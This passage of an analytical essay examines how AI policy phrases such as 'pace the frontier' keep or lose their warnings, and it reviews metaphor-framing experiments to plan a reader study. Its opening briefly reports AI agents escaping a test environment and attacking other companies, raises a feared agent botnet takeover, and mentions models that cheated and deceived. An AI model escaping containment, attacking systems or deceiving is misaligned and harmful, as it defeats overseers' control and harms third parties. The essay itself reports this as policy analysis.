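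Amodei went further in September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and in July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

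He distinguished pacing from halting, and said pacing meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and giving outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so. He proposed first giving evaluators the same access as employees, then adding coordination among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

He also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 researchers had models that cheated and deceived, so they could use extra time well. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the extra time would go to research and not to better products.

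In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made pacing the last of five principles for legislation. He listed speed limits on recursive self-improvement separately, so "pacing" had a somewhat narrower meaning than in September. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

People outside Anthropic quickly took up the idea, and some also used the words. The July signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a senior executive at Google DeepMind, who joined in making the request more than they borrowed it from Anthropic. OpenAI then issued a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may at some point need "to pace the rate of AI advancement". Altman said much the same on a podcast that month, and said that society might need time "to harden around some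 of these new capability levels". Both are variants that use the same verb with a different object.

A columnist for Deseret News (2026), a newspaper in Utah, described the July statement as one of several calls to slow AI down until people can be sure that humans remain in control. The columnist mentioned the same harm as the statement but called the tools "the brakes".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, used the phrase "pace the frontier" to criticize Amodei. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to regulate and was about to sell shares. His title highlights that the phrase omits who sets the pace, just as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" omits who owns the datacenter. Amodei's answer includes governments as well as companies, so Karpf's objection applies better to the phrase,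 and to Amodei's role as its best-known advocate, than to the whole plan.

A search of bills and official statements would show whether legislatures or ministries have adopted the phrase. They could also adopt parts of the plan without using the phrase. Amodei wrote in November that the White House accord had advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The controls, audits and board oversight that Mascellino lists would help outsiders check what companies do, but none of them limits how fast companies develop AI.

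Headline writers mostly replaced "pace" with "slow". The Next Web's headline on the July statement, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, fairly described a request for tools. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request, since the employees had asked only for the ability to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) made the same substitution, which was accurate by then because Amodei had used the verb "slow" himself.

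These headlines drop the phrase and keep the message, the reverse of what happened to "country of geniuses". They also rarely give the reason for the slowdown. The summary under ABC7's headline says that the signatories wanted safety and security measures to catch up, but doesn't mention that they feared losing control of AI. "Slowdown" implies that something is going too fast, but readers have to learn elsewhere what might happen as a result.

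### Does the warning have to be in the words?

The table compares all five phrases.

| Phrase | Origin | Warning at the source | Framing in policy | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Amodei, October 2024 | None beside the phrase in 2024; five classes of risk in 2026 | Mostly capability | Appeared when a speaker added a harm |
| "The Intelligence Age" | Altman, September 2024 | "High-stakes challenges", harm unspecified | Opportunity and rivalry | OpenAI left it out of its March 2025 submission |
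| "Frontier AI" | Researchers and companies, 2023 | Dangerous capabilities in one definition, none in the other | Risk (misuse, loss of control) in 2023; risk (cyberattack) and national leadership in 2025–26 | Survived where officials used the term to select models for scrutiny |
| "Superintelligence" | Good's idea, 1965; Bostrom's book, 2014 | Loss of control, in the argument around the definition | A threat or a prize in Congress; a name for all AI since September 2026 | Lasted for decades by association; absent from the government's definition |
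| "Pace the frontier" | AI company employees, July 2026 | Loss of control, in the same short statement | A request for tools; later a principle for legislation | Mostly survived as "slowdown", often without the harm |

One hypothesis is that people who quote a phrase keep its warning only when the warning is part of the phrase or of a binding definition. "The Intelligence Age" fits this hypothesis well, because the warning was in the rest of Altman's sentence, no rule required anyone to repeat it, and his own company cut it. Most uses of "country of geniuses" also fit.

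"Superintelligence" is the clearest counterexample. Neither the word nor Bostrom's definition mentions harm, and no law required anybody to connect the word with harm, yet for years people heard it as a warning. Repetition by a community of writers and campaigners seems to have been enough. Associations built this way are slow to form and fragile. This one took decades to build, and a single order from Trump gave the word an official meaning that leaves out harm.

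That order also counts against the second half of the hypothesis. A binding definition preserves whatever its drafters put into it, which may not include a warning. The US government's definition of Super Intelligence binds federal agencies but doesn't mention harm, and California's definition of a frontier model binds companies but gives only a number. California preserves the warning through the duty to address catastrophic risk, so it would be more accurate to say that binding duties preserve warnings.

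Fortune's report on Amodei's second essay is a smaller counterexample, because it kept the phrase and the national security threat together. A warning can evidently stay with a phrase the first time it is quoted if the speaker places the two close enough together, though Fortune's February article used the phrase without the warning.

"Pace the frontier" fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. The phrase contains a remedy but no harm, so by itself it isn't a warning under the coding rules. But people find it hard to report a demand to slow down without giving a reason, whereas they can report that AI will be very clever without giving one. A call to prohibit superintelligence, or a rule that singles out frontier models for tests, is also hard to report without a reason. This suggests a revised hypothesis, that a warning survives when the phrase is part of a request that would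 make little sense without the warning.

Five phrases can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it, especially since it was formed after seeing the evidence. "Pace the frontier" also had an advantage in timing, apart from its grammar. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and the employees published their statement a week later, when reporters already had a dangerous event to write about, whatever the phrase. Stan's account of Senator Moreno's complaint shows that the phrase's best-known user had a reputation for alarm by October, which might lead journalists to hear a warning in almost anything he said. A fairer comparison would use articles from months without an incident and check whether those that mention pacing still explain what it is meant to prevent.

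## Whether a phrase changes what readers think

Coding can show that a text contains a warning, but not whether readers took it in. An official could have read the passage on biological weapons in Anthropic's March 2025 filing and soon forgotten it. The forum writer who was alarmed by Amodei's optimistic essay saw a danger that Amodei had barely mentioned. Only research on readers can show how often either happens, and whether a phrase's wording makes much difference.

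### Why people repeat some phrases

A phrase can only affect people who encounter it, so it helps if others want to repeat it. *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) tests whether wording alone can make a line memorable. This is hard to test because famous lines often come from famous speakers at dramatic moments. The researchers took the lines that IMDb users had listed as memorable from roughly 1,000 films. They paired each one with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character as close by in the script as possible, which gave them about 2,200 pairs.

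In about 60 percent of the pairs, the memorable line used less common words than its partner, judged against a collection of news text. Its grammar was no more unusual, and by one measure it was more ordinary. Memorable lines also used "a" and "an" more often and had fewer pronouns such as "he" or "they", which refer to something said earlier. The researchers called such lines "portable" because they are easy to use in a new setting.

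Wording explains only part of what people remember. A program that used all of these features picked the memorable line 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About 11,300 people who tried an online version of the task averaged 72 percent.

"A country of geniuses in a datacenter" looks like this kind of line. Its combination of nouns is very unusual, but its grammar is as ordinary as that of "a bowl of apples in a kitchen". It has two indefinite articles and no pronouns. Anyone who quotes only the phrase drops the word "this", which referred back to Amodei's list and showed that the phrase had a definition. The phrase's ability to stand alone may therefore help explain both why people repeat it and why they so often leave out its context.

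That is a conjecture, and some evidence goes against it. After Clark used the phrase, fourteen House members asked questions and none of them repeated it, while "frontier AI", a much duller term, ended up in California law. It is also easy to find memorable features in a phrase that is already famous. A fair test would follow the film study by pairing many phrases by company leaders with less quoted ones of the same length from the same essays.

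### A beast or a virus

People can repeat a phrase without changing their minds. The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change what people want done comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed investigating root causes or making reforms such as better schools.

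In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two versions differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". The gap was similar, at 71 to 54 percent. Few people in either experiment thought the metaphor had influenced them. Only 3 percent of the students chose it as the most influential part of the text, and most chose the statistics.

Two of the later experiments suggest limits to the effect. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without the metaphor, and their proposals did not differ. In the other, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which aspect of the city they would investigate, and found an effect when the metaphor opened the paragraph but none when it came at the end. Amodei put his phrase after the list it summarises, so if the result about position holds for other metaphors, the phrase would have less effect on how people read the definition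 in his essay than in testimony that opens with it.

A more important difference from Amodei's phrase is that both metaphors in the crime experiments present crime as a kind of threat people already know how to handle. In a preliminary survey of 28 people, everyone who imagined a real beast wanted to capture it, and everyone who imagined a real virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. A country of geniuses has no such standard response. People might want to trade with it, hire its citizens or arm themselves against it, so even if metaphors do guide reasoning, this one may lead different readers to different conclusions.

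### The failed replication and the reply

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up with four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them.

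They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", which the original studies lacked. They also removed other wording that might have supported the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", from half of the texts. In the first two experiments, they asked people about policy before and after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word they had seen. Had the researchers tested only one metaphorical text, they could easily have attributed this change to the metaphor.

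The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, which gave them less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people, and analysed data from 1,026 in the fourth experiment.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), the average rating of neighbourhood watch programmes fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014. They combined data from the fourth replication experiment with data from a new experiment of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0 percent of people who had read crime described as a beast and 29.6 percent of those who had read it described as a virus. When neighbourhood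 watch was counted as enforcement, as it had been before, the combined data showed a difference in the opposite direction.

Recoding data after seeing the results invites suspicion, but a separate survey supported this change. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. Its 521 participants chose between street patrols and education, and 61.0 percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.039).

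The effect, if real, is probably much smaller than it first appeared. The gap was 18 percentage points in the first experiment and about 8 in the 2015 experiment, although the tasks differed. The 2011 paper said that a single metaphor could produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment, the gap between the parties was 22 points, almost three times the metaphor's.

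### Many experiments together

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 91 experiments with 34,783 participants in total, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. Each experiment compared a metaphorical political message with a non-metaphorical one. The paper reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

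The overall effect was 0.11. It was only 0.04 for metaphorical words, such as calling politics a "battle", and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts, which organise a whole message and need not involve any metaphorical words. For example, a news report can treat an election as a race just by concentrating on who is ahead. Amodei's phrase on its own is closer to a metaphorical word, and his 2026 thought experiment is closer to a metaphorical concept, so there is some reason to expect a larger effect from the thought experiment than from the phrase.

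Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphorical words had a larger effect on beliefs, such as how threatening something is (0.27), than on attitudes, such as which policy people prefer (0.03). So the phrase might change what people expect AI to be without changing which AI policies they prefer. Even these modest figures may be slightly too high, since the average effect was 0.13 in journal studies and 0.05 in dissertations and other sources, though that difference could be due to chance.

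An older meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found a similarly small average effect, a correlation of 0.07 (a d of about 0.14). The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor early on, did not extend it, and applied it to a familiar subject. A message that opens with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" meets most of these conditions, but most people are not familiar with powerful AI and may be hearing the phrase for that very reason.

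Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing in general and concluded that linguistic framing is powerful but that "its effects are not inevitable". "Powerful" seems too strong for metaphorical words in politics.

### Experiments on AI

The experiment closest to a test of Amodei's phrase tested wording that makes AI sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave four groups of Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles warning of disaster, including a claim that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers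 analysed answers from 815 people, 97 of them in the disaster group.

Human-sounding language made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The warnings, however, lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes, not their size, using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions of AI's social impact had changed as if they had not, and 37 times as likely for confidence in safety testing.

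Even the explicit warnings had an inconclusive effect on people's concern about losing control of AI, perhaps because the group was small. The disaster group also had no comparison group of its own, only answers from before and after the reading.

"Geniuses" compares AI to people much more strongly than "how they think" does, so the null result may not apply to it. Still, the experiment suggests that a statement of danger is more likely to warn readers than words that make AI sound like a person.

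Other experiments have compared messages about harm with messages about benefit. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, while the negative ones increased support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, using headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, and the headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from immediate harms.

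The kind of harm a message warns about also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A speaker who follows "a country of geniuses" with a warning about unemployment might therefore get a stronger response than one who warns of a military takeover.

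Two older experiments are relevant to how people use the phrase in Washington. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as "Pandora's box". The Pandora's box metaphor already implies harm, at least for readers who know the myth. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, tested several messages about an arms race with China. Most had little effect, but one led to a 27 percent reduction in agreement that America should invest more in military AI.

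None of these researchers tested "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a few web searches found no other experiment that did.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could test the phrase by randomly assigning people to read one of four short texts.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain description | Developers expect AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies |
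| Bare phrase | Developers expect AI that will be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
| Phrase with the 2024 gloss | The phrase, then the plain description |
| Phrase with the 2026 scenario | The phrase and the plain description, then a literal country of 50 million geniuses and a security adviser's questions about what it wants, who controls it and whose jobs it will take |

The plain description and the version with the 2024 gloss give readers the same facts, so any difference in their responses comes from the phrase. Comparing responses to the gloss and the scenario shows what the threat adds. Responses to the bare phrase show what people understand when someone quotes Amodei without explaining the phrase. None of the texts should name him or Anthropic, because some participants will have opinions about both. Neutral sentences about the history of computing could make the texts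 equally long.

These four versions can't show whether the phrase makes a warning more or less effective, because the only text with a warning also contains the phrase. A fifth version that described the same dangers in plain words, without mentioning a country or geniuses, would show this.

Participants should first say in their own words what they expect such AI to do. If the researcher asks about weapons or unemployment first, people may mention dangers they would not have thought of themselves. *From tools to thieves* (2025) used a related method to find out how people see AI, collecting the metaphors they chose for it. Two coders who don't know which text each participant read could then record every harm and benefit in the answers.

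Surveys should ask about perceived risk and perceived benefit separately. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a single scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk". Someone who expects both cures and catastrophes would probably choose the middle, and so would someone who expects neither. Two better questions would ask how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society, each on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Further questions should ask about job losses, loss of control, biological weapons and another country getting ahead. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) provides a baseline for the risk question. In October 2025, 48.6 percent of 2,519 American adults thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

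For policy, participants could rate their support for:

- mandatory outside tests before a company releases an advanced model
- stricter controls on chip exports to China
- faster permits for power stations that supply datacenters
- a pause on building new datacenters
- federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI

At about the same time, a separate group of people should say which of these policies suits a hope, a rivalry or a named danger. The argument over neighbourhood watch shows why the researcher shouldn't assume the answers. Responses about mandatory testing could be particularly hard to interpret, because the warnings in Hou and colleagues' experiment made people doubt that testing works. A frightened reader might support testing less and a pause more.

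### How many people it would need

For a comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

Here d is the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. The value of a depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researcher accepts, and b on the chance of detecting a real effect. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. For a small effect of 0.2,

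n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The experiment has three main outcomes, though: perceived risk, perceived benefit and support for one policy chosen in advance. Each test adds a chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5 percent among the three tests raises a to about 2.39 and n to about 520, so four versions need about 2,100 people. Steen and colleagues had to exclude about 15 percent of the participants in their largest experiment, so the researcher should recruit about 2,500. Adding the fifth version would raise this to roughly 3,100.

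The required sample size grows very quickly as the effect shrinks. This table uses the stricter value of a and leaves out the allowance for exclusions. The second column assumes that about half of people start out thinking AI is very risky and that opinions roughly follow a bell curve.

| Effect (d) | Approximate change in the share who think AI very risky | People per version | Four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
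| 0.20, a conventional small effect | 8 percentage points | 520 | 2,100 |
| 0.11, the average for political metaphors | 4 points | 1,730 | 6,900 |
| 0.04, the average for metaphorical words | 1.6 points | 13,100 | 52,000 |

An experiment with 2,500 people could therefore detect an effect that is small by the usual convention, but it would very likely miss one as small as metaphorical words usually produce. If it found no difference, the researcher could say that the phrase probably doesn't change opinion by 8 points, but not that it has no effect. It is doubtful that finding an effect of 1.6 points would be worth the expense, unless people hear the phrase repeatedly and the effect accumulates.

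A study would need fewer participants if it asked them about AI a week before they read the text, because the researcher could take their earlier opinions into account. Asking immediately before they read it might influence their later answers. Steen and colleagues dropped the earlier questions from their last two experiments because of this possibility.

The results would apply to members of the public who read one text once. Legislators have staff, prepared questions and party positions, and there are too few of them for an experiment of this size. A researcher could try a smaller version with legislative staff, but it would detect only large effects.

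The experiment could also test whether people pass a warning on. A week later, participants would write what they remembered of the text for someone who had not read it. Coders would record who repeated the phrase and who named a harm. If people who read the 2026 scenario mostly remembered the country of geniuses and forgot the adviser's questions, the phrase might be keeping them from remembering the warning. The fifth version would be needed to check this, because people may forget a warning in plain words just as quickly.
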